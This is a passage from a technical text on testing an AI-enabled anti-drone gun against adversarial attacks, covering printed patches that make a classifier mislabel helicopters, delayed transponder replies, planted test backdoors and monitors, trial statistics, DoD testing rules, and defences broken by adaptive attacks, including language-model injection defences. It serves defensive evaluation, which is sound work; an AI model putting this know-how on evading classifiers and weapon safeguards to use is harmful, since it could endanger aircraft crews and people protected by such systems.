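### Turning the threat model into test cases

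A test case has to specify who is attacking, what they know and can reach, the conditions, and the event that counts as success. A threat-model entry such as "an opponent might alter the scene in front of the camera" leaves these open, so nobody can run it as a test. In one possible test case, the small group outside the fence, with no inside knowledge, has fixed a printed panel 2 metres wide to the side of a helicopter. The attack succeeds if the model gives the helicopter a drone score above 0.9 at any point between 1 km and 300 metres from the gun. If success instead means that the gun starts a countdown, this becomes a different test, and the same panel will probably have a different success rate.

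Suppose the testers want five distances, five viewing angles, four patterns, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather, and a friendly reply that arrives on time, late or never. That makes 3,600 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in some run. Here that takes at least 25 runs, because every distance must be tested at every angle. The plan will test each pattern with a late reply, for example, but it may miss a pattern that works only at 300 metres, in low sun and with no reply, because that failure depends on four particular values at once. Covering every set of three values would take at least 100 runs.

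Testers can decide which combinations deserve more than one run by drawing the chain of events from the false input to the shot. For the gun, the panel leads to a score above 0.9, no reply arrives, a countdown runs, the operator doesn't press stop, and the gun fires. Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew similar chains for vehicles and graded each error on properties such as precision, strength and steadiness. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot get their top grade for steadiness, although tracking software may later fill the gaps. Two experts drew each chain separately and then settled their differences. The grades are coarse, but testers can use them to identify cases that could never lead to a shot before paying for a helicopter.

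As controls, the testers should also fly the same approaches with no panel and with a panel of the same size that carries a random pattern. If the random panel causes errors nearly as often as the computed one, the gun has a worse problem than the testers thought, because an attacker needs no skill to exploit it.

### Attacking the model alone

In the cheapest trials, testers digitally alter recorded footage of helicopters, drones and birds. They should begin with full knowledge of the model, so they need the manufacturer's files. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, makes program managers responsible for giving testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Under the manual, test organisations should also help write contracts that secure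 access to the trained model.

Testers should attack the version of the model that runs on the gun, because manufacturers often compress a model to fit on a small computer. Compression changes the model's internal numbers and can change which patterns fool it. The manual requires an evaluation of these effects. It also notes that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a result for last year's model may not hold for a retrained one.

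A computer can try thousands of patterns overnight, so this is the best stage for finding weaknesses. A success proves that some input makes the model err. If the testers allowed only printable colours and realistic sizes, that input is also a fair candidate for a physical attack. But the test doesn't show that anyone could put the pattern in front of the camera, or that the gun would act on the error.

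A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may be robust or the testers may have searched badly. If the model has a defence, the testers also have to redesign the attack to beat it before a failed attack is much evidence of robustness.

### Why a fooled model may leave the system unharmed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether well-known attacks that hide stop signs from a detection model would make a complete driving system run the sign. Earlier researchers had measured how often the model missed the sign. None of the representative attacks that Wang and colleagues tested made the system run it.

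Simple arithmetic helps explain why. A car travelling at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{12^2}{2\times 3}=24\text{ metres}$$

to stop. A pattern that hides the sign at 60 metres but fails at 30 changes nothing, because the car still sees the sign in time. Averaged over all distances, that pattern might nonetheless have an impressive success rate. Wang and colleagues identified two faults in the earlier designs. The attackers had optimised their patterns for sign sizes that did not match what an approaching camera sees, and they had ignored how the car moves and what the rest of its software does with a detection.

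The team then designed an attack on the whole system and reported that the rate of traffic violations rose by around 70%. A manufacturer that had tested a complete car against only the older attacks would have recorded no violations, even though the car was still vulnerable.

Later work shows that, conversely, an attack can score poorly against the model but work well against the system. Xie and colleagues scored their umbrellas frame by frame before printing them. A frame counted as a success only if the tracking box shrank below a set share of the umbrella, stayed inside it and kept a high enough confidence score. They averaged the results over a range of thresholds, some very strict. Against one tracking model, their simpler pattern scored 17%. In the hand-carried runs described earlier, the same pattern brought the drone within 6 metres every time but never within half a metre.

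The same 17% therefore accompanied complete success at one goal and complete failure at another. The pattern that transferred best to unfamiliar tracking models averaged only 18.2% on this measure, and Xie and colleagues judged that enough to affect commercial drones. An assessor who required at least 20% at the model stage would have rejected this attack.

A drone's errors help the attacker by building on each other, because each one brings the drone closer to the pattern. Errors in reading a stop sign don't build up this way. For the gun, the transponder's friendly reply matters more than either effect, because a working transponder prevents a countdown however often the model errs.

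The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) makes the general point that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. An assessor would therefore use results from the model to choose attacks for the next stage and exclude those results from the final failure rate.

### Simulation

A simulation connects the model to the tracker, the decision logic and a moving aircraft, so that each error can affect what happens next. Testers can repeat the same scenario, such as the shooting down of a helicopter, a thousand times, so they have little reason to report single runs. Simulation is also well suited to varying the timing of an attack, adding a second hostile drone, or making the camera and the radio fail together.

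The results of simulated tests depend on how well the simulated sensors copy the real ones. A simulated camera may leave out the vibration of the mast, the haze over a runway or the way print fades in sunlight, any of which can stop an adversarial pattern from working. The gripper backdoor described earlier lost most of its success on a physical arm, and nobody could have predicted the size of that drop from the simulation.

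The Department of Defense requires programs to verify and validate their simulations, particularly how faithfully the simulations represent the system and its environment. To check this, testers can run perhaps 40 cases both in the simulator and in the field. Suppose an adversarial pattern succeeds in 24 of the simulated cases and 8 of the real ones. The simulator may still be useful for ranking patterns, but the testers should not report the simulated 60% as the success rate in the field. If the simulator also ranks the patterns wrongly, they need to fix it before using it to choose field trials.

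### Real hardware with injected signals

In the next stage, the testers feed signals into the gun's own computers, camera and radio under controlled conditions. For instance, they can connect a signal generator to the radio by cable so that no signal leaks out and disturbs nearby aircraft. When real equipment runs against a simulated outside world, engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing.

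This stage is the best for finding timing faults. For example, to test the gun's two-second wait for a friendly reply, the testers delay the reply by 0 to 4 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and repeat each delay 20 times. At ten seconds each, the 820 runs take a little over two hours. The results would expose the flaw described earlier, that a late reply does not cancel a countdown, which a designer might miss even after reading the code many times.

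Another reason to test with the real equipment is that the camera can change the result. Xie and colleagues first filmed their printed umbrellas with a high-resolution phone, then mounted a much coarser camera on their drone. The box depended more on distance with the coarser camera. Testers who film the patterned helicopter with another camera may therefore measure a different effect from the one the pattern would have on the gun.

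Injecting a false signal into the radio by cable shows how the gun responds to it, but testers still have to find out how often an opponent could get the signal there. A signal that enters the radio cleanly on a bench may never reach it when sent from a van behind a hangar.

### Field trials with a red team

In the field trial, a red team, which plays the opponent, faces the complete gun at a test range, with a trained crew at the screen and real aircraft overhead. The testers disarm the gun and record any command to fire. They should use two red teams, each with the money, knowledge and access described in the threat model for one of the base's two opponents.

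The red team must be free to adapt. If its members have to submit their patterns a month ahead and present them in a fixed order, the trial only measures how the gun performs against those patterns. A real opponent would watch the first attempt fail, reprint the panel overnight and return when the sun was low. The team should also be free to target the crew's attention, perhaps by sending up cheap balloons for three evenings before a serious attempt.

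The crew should not know which approaches are attacks. Even so, people who know they are in a trial tend to watch the screen more closely than they would during routine operation, so a good stopping rate in a short trial is probably higher than the crew would achieve in normal use. Longer trials with few attacks give a more accurate figure, though they cost more.

Safety limits what the team can test. For example, testers won't jam navigation signals around a helicopter with people aboard. CNAS argues that test safety policies should take account of the different risk to human life when systems are uncrewed, which could speed up trials with friendly drones. For helicopters, the testers may have to use an uncrewed aircraft of similar shape, and then show that the model reacts to it as it does to a crewed helicopter.

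If the red team succeeds, the trial shows what no earlier stage can, that the attack works on the whole system, against people, under at least one set of real conditions. How much a failed attempt shows depends on the team's skill and how long it tried.

### What to record

Testers need to record each trial in enough detail to tell later which part of the chain withstood the attack. Recording only whether the attack succeeded wastes most of the effort put into the trial.

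| Measure | What the testers write down for the gun |
|---|---|
| Success rate by goal | Separate counts for a helicopter scored as a drone, a countdown, a fire command and a missed hostile drone |
| Distance | Where the score first passed 0.9 and where it fell back |
| Time under attack | How long the attack ran before it worked, and the longest unbroken spell of the wrong label |
| Attacker effort | Money, working hours, failed attempts and inside knowledge |
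| Detection | Who or what noticed the attack, and how long before the gun would have fired |
| Final system action | Fired, held fire, stopped by the operator, or switched off by the crew |

Detection rate is the measure most likely to mislead, because it doesn't show whether the alarm came in time. An alarm that always goes off seven seconds after the countdown starts has a detection rate of 100%, even though the gun has already fired by then. Test reports should therefore give the time to detection alongside the rate.

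Attacker effort is hard to measure because the red team learns as it goes. If the team spends 200 hours finding a pattern and ten minutes using it, the first attack takes about 200 hours, but later attacks with the same pattern take only ten minutes each. Testers should record both figures.

### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the field trial includes 300 attacked approaches by friendly helicopters carrying the printed panel. The model misclassifies the aircraft as a drone, with a score above 0.9, in 120 of them. The estimated rate is $\hat p=120/300=40\%$. With $n$ independent trials, an approximate 95% interval is

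$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.40\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{300}}=0.40\pm0.055$$

or 34.5% to 45.5%. The 40% will go into the estimate of unintended engagements, but it is a rate of wrong labels. The rate of shots will be lower if the friendly reply or the operator intervenes.

Now suppose the transponder worked on all 300 approaches and the gun never started a countdown. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true chance of a countdown is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

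$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1\%$$

If a system has no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/n$. Zero failures in 300 trials are thus compatible with a countdown in one of every hundred attacks. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total.

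If test flights make 12 approaches an hour at $5,000 per flight hour (both figures are invented), 300 trials cost $125,000 and 3,000 cost $1.25 million. Assessors therefore want to use the simulator for rare failures, which makes it very important whether anyone has checked the simulator against real flights.

The formulas assume that the trials are independent, and trials flown on the same evening usually aren't. They share the light, the haze, the crew and often the panel. Suppose the testers flew the 300 approaches on ten evenings, 30 at a time. Statisticians describe the similarity within groups with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if trials from one evening are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result. The data are then worth about

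$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials, where $m$ is the number per evening. With $\rho=0.1$, a modest value, the 300 approaches are worth 77. The interval for the 40% rate widens to roughly 29% to 51%, and the upper bound after zero failures rises from 1% to almost 4%. Flying ten approaches on each of 30 evenings would be better value, if less convenient. Video frames are worse still, since 600 frames from one ten-second clip may contain little more information than one trial.

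Picking the best attack creates a different bias. Suppose the red team has 20 patterns, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each on 30 approaches. By luck, the best one will score about 46% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the danger, so the testers should choose the pattern on one set of flights and measure its success rate on another.

### Why the bounds hold only for the attacks tried

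Let $p_a$ be the failure rate under attack $a$, and let $A$ be the set of attacks open to the opponent. The assessor wants to know

$$\max_{a\in A}p_a$$

but a test gives information only about the attacks in it. Suppose the 300 approaches consisted of ten attacks with 30 trials each, and none caused a countdown. The bound of 1% then applies to an opponent who picks one of the ten attacks at random, which no sensible opponent would do. For any single attack, the evidence is 30 clean trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

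A test that covers ten attacks would not reveal an eleventh that nobody thought of, even one that could work every time. Running 3,000 trials of the first ten would not help. Generalizing from test results is usually justified by random sampling, but an opponent does not choose attacks at random, and testers have no list of possible attacks to sample from.

Variety is worth more than repetition, then, once the testers have a rough rate for each known attack. There is also a way to judge whether the red team was running out of ideas. Suppose several teams, working separately, achieve 12 successful attacks of seven different kinds, and five of those kinds occur only once. A method known as the Good–Turing estimate takes the number of successes whose kind occurred only once and divides it by the number of successes:

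$$\frac{5}{12}\approx42\%$$

The estimated chance that the next success would be of a kind nobody had seen is 42%. It would be close to zero if every kind found so far had turned up several times. The estimate assumes that the opponent thinks much as the red teams do, which is a large assumption about a foreign intelligence service. Even so, 42% is a strong reason to keep testing, and an assessor can calculate the figure from records the testers should be keeping anyway.

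When a red team finds nothing, an honest report describes how much effort the team made, for example, "Four skilled people with full knowledge of the model failed in three weeks." A commander can use that to judge the risk from a small group of attackers near the site, but it is much less reassuring about an opponent with a year to work.

### What American rules require

Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they were procured. This must include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, and operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. The section also requires repeated cyber testing.

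For systems that include AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". Under that phrase alone, a gun whose requirements never mention adversarial inputs could pass without facing any. The section's opening words make this less likely by stating that the purpose of all this testing is to ensure the system functions properly against adaptive adversaries. A careful assessor would still check that the written requirements name the attacks.

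Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Adversarial testing is a good way to check this. Once the red team finds a pattern that fools the system, testers can time how long the manufacturer takes to deliver a corrected model, then let the red team attack it again.

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, fills in much of what the directive leaves open. It lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" alongside accuracy, precision and recall as a measure of a model's performance, but only as an example in brackets. The passage on testing the model in the presence of adversarial attacks describes what such testing "may" include. The wording is firmest for live-fire testing, which in this manual extends to cyber and electronic attack and "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and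 extraction".

Interrogation here means querying the system for information. The glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, whereas security researchers normally mean stealing a model or its training data, so a test plan should specify which one the testers will attempt. Testing must also consider the larger attack surface created by the data, the model and the sensors. The manual relies partly on another manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), for the detailed procedures.

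Several provisions match the stages above. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and must consider the consequences of vulnerabilities. They must assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which includes unfamiliar examples and allows for spurious inputs. It makes sense to keep the red team's patterns from developers too, because a developer who has them can train the model to resist those patterns and little else.

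The manual sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum number of trials, so each program has to do the arithmetic on the previous pages itself. It also expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. It covers the gun's classifier, which was trained on labelled images. If the base replaced the classifier with a model that writes descriptions of each track, the manual would no longer cover the part most likely to follow instructions written on a banner, although the directive still would. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate guidance for the earlier stages of development.

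Cyber testing has its own, older and more detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation*, first issued in 2020, requires operational cyber tests to have representative users and a realistic environment, including the network's defenders and help desk where relevant. The Pentagon's operational-test office, DOT&E (2014), had already described an "adversarial assessment" of whether a unit using the system can carry out its missions under realistic cyberattack. For the gun, that would include how the crew responds when its screen shows information that makes no sense. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff in 2025, which affects how much testing it can now oversee.

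The newest manual is the Department of War's (formerly Department of Defense) *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February. It prescribes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, by teams independent of the developers. Some tests are done with the defenders' help, and others use an attacker's methods. When one event includes both, the teams must keep them from interfering with each other. Testers must measure how well a system prevents, detects, contains and recovers from attacks, including on networks that are slow or keep dropping out. They must also evaluate effects that spread from the network into the physical world, which for the gun means a delayed stop command or a falsified reply.

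Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the manual also puts more weight on supply-chain risk, through which a backdoor would arrive. The Department of War says that none of this replaces operational testing. The rules permit, and in places encourage, testing cyberattacks and altered scenes together, but someone has to plan the joint test.

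### The National Academies report and DARPA's programmes

Some of these ideas appear in the 2023 National Academies report, which predates the 2024 manual. Its committee wanted the Air Force to extend ordinary cyber testing with attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. It also called for well-resourced red teams that have current knowledge of attacks and work closely with the official testers.

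The committee's most practical suggestion is for testers to plant a backdoor of their own, since they cannot try every trigger an enemy might use. They would train a copy of the gun's model to label orange drones as birds, install it on a test gun, and check whether the monitoring software detects the backdoor. The method's weakness is that a monitor that looks for a general decline in performance may catch a clumsy backdoor but miss one that affects a single drone on a single day. The planted backdoor should therefore be as narrow as that.

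The committee expected attacks on AI to develop rapidly at first, as cyberattacks had in the early 2000s, and more complete defences and agreed terms to come later. Catalogues such as NIST's now provide agreed terms, but defences have developed more slowly.

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Its most visible results are tools for testers. One is Armory, a platform for running the same attacks repeatedly against different defences. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. In 2024 DARPA was transferring the programme's work to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

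These tools make digital tests much easier to repeat and compare, whereas before, researchers tested each defence in their own way. The tools help less with the later stages. Photographs of patches can show how printing and daylight affect a detector's response, but not how a gun and its crew react to a patterned helicopter. No public result seems to guarantee the robustness of a complete fielded system.

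DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025. It is meant to build a standing AI red team that can assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft close to deployment, in operational exercises. The team is to combine physical attacks, adversarial machine learning, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates from these exercises, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well American systems withstand such a team, or how many of the laboratory attacks still work in the field.

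## How much credit to give a defence

When a red team's attack succeeds, the manufacturer usually adds a defence, and the assessor has to decide how much it lowers the estimated risk. That depends partly on how much the defence reduces the attack success rate. It also depends on whether the defence might make the system miss real targets, raise false alarms or react too slowly, and whether an opponent who learns how it works could get round it.

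### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence is to show the model attacked images during training, with their correct labels. In its strongest form, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

For each training image, the inner step searches $A(x)$ for the input that most increases the model's loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The search is slow, so developers often compute a few patches in advance and paste them into the training images.

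Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this less demanding version on the object detector YOLOv10. They computed a patch that hid people, retrained the detector on images in which about a quarter of the people carried it, and computed a new patch against the retrained detector. They ran this cycle five times. On clean images, the detector's average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are right, stayed close to 59 out of 100.

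However, new patches still worked. When each retraining used only the latest patch, patches lowered the score by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Keeping earlier patches in the training data helped, but Bayer and colleagues concluded that training alone is not enough. Retraining also partly helped the attacker, because patches computed against retrained models transferred better to other detectors.

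They also warn that a detector trained on too many patched people may treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there. For the gun, a false detection would be the dangerous error. A model trained with patterns only on drones could misclassify a helicopter as a drone because it carries a pattern, so the training set also needs patterned helicopters and birds.

Another drawback is that robustness takes far more data than ordinary accuracy does, according to *ARMOR* (2026), which applies patch training to aerial images. A military may have few pictures of a new enemy drone. Clean accuracy can also fall by more than it did for YOLOv10. *FrameShield* (2025), on robust video monitoring, describes a loss of clean accuracy as intrinsic to this kind of training.

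### Finding the patch

Other defences look for a patch in the image and then remove it or raise an alarm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches that hid people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision under attack was 31. The table gives the results for four defences that search for patches. The lowest score is the worst result for any detector and attack.

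| Defence | Average precision under attack | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61 | 21 | 44 milliseconds |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 47 | 459 milliseconds |
| PAD | 76 | 41 | About 30 seconds |
| NutNet | 77 | 56 | 71 milliseconds |

A hostile drone flies 600 metres in 30 seconds, so PAD is too slow to be useful to the gun, whatever its score. PAD also did worse with printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. In a weapon that holds fire when it detects bystanders, such a filter could prevent the weapon from detecting them.

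False alarms matter even at low rates, because attacks are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of attacks and also goes off on 2% of ordinary friendly passes. With 660 passes a month, the crew gets about 158 false alarms a year. If there is one real attack a year, about one alarm in 180 is genuine, and the crew will probably have stopped paying attention to alarms before the genuine one sounds.

### What a certificate guarantees

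A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed. For patches, the proof usually relies on masks. Software covers part of the image with a blank rectangle, runs the model, and repeats this with the rectangle in other positions until it has fully covered every place a patch could fit.

Suppose the model labels the clean image correctly with the mask in every position. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask position hides all of it. In that position, the model receives the same input as it would without the patch, so it gives the correct label. The labels across all mask positions are therefore either all correct or in disagreement, and disagreement raises an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this guarantee, under which the system detects every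 harmful patched version of a certified image.

For a square image of side $L$, a square mask of side $M$ and a square patch of side $p$, the number of mask positions is

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{L}{M-p}\right\rceil^2$$

An image 224 pixels wide, with a patch covering about 2% of it ($p=32$) and a mask of 64 pixels, needs $N=49$ runs of the model. Recovering the right label is harder than raising an alarm, because the patch remains visible in most of the masked copies and can influence their labels. Earlier recovery methods needed a number of runs that grew with the square of $N$, or about 2,400 here. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed a method whose number of runs grows only in proportion to $N$, and they report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than the previous leading method.

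Their guarantee covers a patch with any content in any position, but it assumes the patch is a single rectangle of known size. For the gun, the patch's size in the image depends on distance. If the camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the model receives the whole image, a panel 2 metres square covers about 0.6% of it at 1 km and 6.5% at 300 metres. A certificate for patches of up to 3%, the largest size that Lyu and colleagues tested on full-sized photographs, would no longer apply once the helicopter came within about 440 metres.

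A certificate also applies to individual images. Nobody has the clean version of an image that an opponent has already attacked, so in the field certificates only provide an estimate of how often similar images would qualify for one.

The type of error a defence prevents also matters. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, a certified defence for object detectors that reduces clean performance by less than 1%. It covers only patches that hide objects, so it might stop a patch from hiding a hostile drone but would not stop one from making a detector mistake a helicopter for a drone. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one patch per scene, two detectors scored 69 and 71 with DetectorGuard, against 87 and 86 with the uncertified NutNet. However, the attack did not target either defence, and uncertified defences look best under those conditions.

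### Checks between sensors and over time

A consistency check compares measurements that ought to agree. The gun can check size, for instance. If the model draws a box $n$ pixels wide around an object and the radar measures its distance as $d$, the object's width is

$$w=\frac{n\,d}{F}$$

With the gun's focal length $F$ of 55,000 pixels, a 12-metre helicopter seen from the side at 1 km gives a box 660 pixels wide. The manufacturer could add a rule that the gun holds fire on anything wider than 1 metre, whatever its label. This rule takes almost no computing time, but it also stops the gun from firing on large hostile drones and doesn't protect friendly drones that are 1 metre wide or less.

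There is little published evidence on checks of this kind. Khan and colleagues find that research on self-driving cars lacks defences that account for consistency between sensors. Sahu and colleagues, whose detector compares overlapping cameras and successive frames, doubt that attacks designed to beat such detectors are feasible against practical real-time systems, partly because of the computing involved. The objection about computing is reasonable if the attacker has to calculate each signal during the attack, but someone who prints a panel can do the computing weeks earlier.

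### Signatures and fixed limits

Digital signatures stop an intruder from altering an update or a camera image on its way to the model. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the data, and the receiver rejects the data if the code does not match. Signatures do not help if the data was already misleading when the sender signed it. A camera will sign an accurate picture of a helicopter with a misleading pattern on it, and a manufacturer may sign a model that contains a backdoor. The receiver will also accept an old signed message that someone sends again, unless the signature covers a timestamp or counter that the receiver checks.

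Signatures can cause accidents too. If a helicopter's key expires because of a clerical error, the gun will reject its friendly reply.

Fixed limits restrict where a system can act and what it can act against. The base could fit steel stops that keep the barrel from pointing along the helicopters' approach path. These would work even if the model, the radio and the display all failed. The truck's map of permitted zones is a weaker limit, because it depends on a satellite position that an opponent can falsify. However, steel stops leave a gap in the defence, which anyone with binoculars can find by watching where the barrel never points.

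### Safeguards in a driver-assistance system

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how well several safeguards work alone and together. They ran OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, in a simulator. They fed in errors of the size that patches had caused in earlier studies, rather than simulating the patches themselves. These errors made the distance to the car ahead wrong by 10 to 38 metres, the steering curve wrong by 3%, or both. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

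| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Simulated driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Learned backup controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

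The top two rows use the same braking rule. Giving it a separate source of data raised its success against false distances from 19% to 100%, which is strong evidence that a safeguard should not share inputs with the system it guards. But the study assumed that the attacker could not reach the separate sensor. An attacker who could fool both sources would bring the success rate back towards 19%.

The command limits stopped OpenPilot from accelerating by more than 2 metres per second squared or braking by more than 3.5. They made little difference when only one value was false, since a car can leave its lane without exceeding either limit. Against the combined attack, the driver prevented 69% of accidents alone but only 38% with command limits. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of combined safeguards to emergency braking overriding the driver, but that cannot be the whole explanation,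 because the 38% comes from runs without emergency braking. An assessor therefore cannot assume that adding a safeguard always helps.

Under the false-distance attack, the learned backup controller cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to under 2%, but the share of runs in which cars left their lane or hit a vehicle beside them rose from 17.5% to 66%. It would therefore have looked successful in a test that counted only forward collisions. The study also gives no rate of unnecessary emergency stops, so the harm the braking would do in ordinary traffic cannot be judged from its results.

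### Retesting with an attacker who knows

Repeating an old attack is a poor test of a new defence, because an attacker who knows about the defence can adapt. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the late-reply flaw by letting a friendly reply cancel the countdown at any time before the shot. The testers repeat their 820 runs, with delays of up to four seconds, and the gun passes them all. An intruder who knows about the change then delays the reply by nine seconds. The gun waits two seconds, counts down for six, and fires before the reply arrives.

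According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a proper retest requires the attacker to design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no limits except those in the threat model. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, someone has to attack the new version.

Researchers adopted this standard because so many defences had failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated all seven at least partly. Such a defence makes the gradient useless for computing an attack but doesn't remove the model's weakness, so an attacker who estimates the gradient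 another way can still succeed.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, one warning sign is an adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence. It probably means the tester adapted the attack badly.

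In adaptive attacks on patch defences, Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed SAC, but PAD held up well. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of computing gradients through PAD's large, complex model. Given what happened in 2018, an assessor should treat that difficulty as a reason for more testing.

A defence can also appear more robust than it is because of how testers define success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add spare labels to a classifier. Standard attacks on these defences stop once they have pushed an image to the easiest wrong label, which is a spare one that does the defender no harm.

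The most recent large evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from producing forbidden content or obeying instructions hidden in their data. Most of the original developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded in all of them. These rates do not apply to the gun's classifier but are more relevant to robots that take written instructions. The human participants' higher success rate is a good reason to include people as well as software in a red team.

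Adaptive attacks may also be getting easier to carry out. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that AI agents could break 13% to 21% of real published image defences without human help. The agents used models from early 2025, so the share is probably higher now. A threat model that assumes the small group outside the fence has no expertise may already be out of date.

### The gun after a defence

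Before the size check was added, the printed panel made the model label the helicopter a drone in 40% of attacked approaches. The testers then fly 300 more approaches with the same panel and the check in place. The model still gives the wrong label, but its bounding box still surrounds the whole helicopter, so the gun rejects the object as too wide and the old attack fails in all 300 trials.

The red team then learns how the check works and designs a panel that makes the model draw its box around a small part of the pattern, much as the umbrellas did with the drones that followed people. This panel gets both a drone score above 0.9 and a width under 1 metre in 60 of 300 approaches.

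The assessor may enter 20%, with a 95% interval of 15.5% to 24.5% if the trials are independent. Entering zero would be wrong because it assumes that the opponent keeps using a panel that no longer works. Pooling the trials into 60 successes out of 600 would also be wrong, because 10% is the rate for an opponent who uses the obsolete panel half the time.

The defence still deserves some credit because it halved the attack success rate. If the testers again flew 30 approaches an evening with a correlation of 0.1, the range widens to about 11% to 29%, which only just avoids overlapping the undefended gun's range of 29% to 51%. The 20% is also the best this red team managed in the time it had, and a better team might succeed more often.

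### When the gun holds fire

The size check is a form of fallback, a switch to a safer state when something seems wrong. A car can slow down gradually. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes planning and control software that adapts to how uncertain the car's perception is, which cut OpenPilot's sideways deviation under attack by 55% to 90%. The gun can only fire or hold fire, and holding fire protects the helicopter but not whatever the hostile drone is about to hit.

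Suppose, using invented figures, that the gun without the size check stops 90% of hostile drones. With the check, blurred images make 3% of ordinary hostile drones seem too wide, and the gun lets those through. An opponent who knows about the check fits a light frame around his drone, which makes it seem too wide 80% of the time.

| Event | Without size check | With size check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and size check accept a patterned helicopter as a drone | 40% | 20% |
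| Ordinary hostile drone gets past | 10% | 13% |
| Hostile drone with a frame gets past | 10% | 82% |

The check makes it harder for the small group to get a helicopter shot down, but much easier for the intelligence service to get one drone through. If patterned helicopters and framed drones are equally common, and ordinary drones are left aside, then for every 100 attempts of each kind the check prevents 20 wrong acceptances of helicopters and lets 72 more drones through. Under these assumptions, it is worth having only if wrongly accepting a helicopter is at least 3.6 times as bad as letting a drone through.

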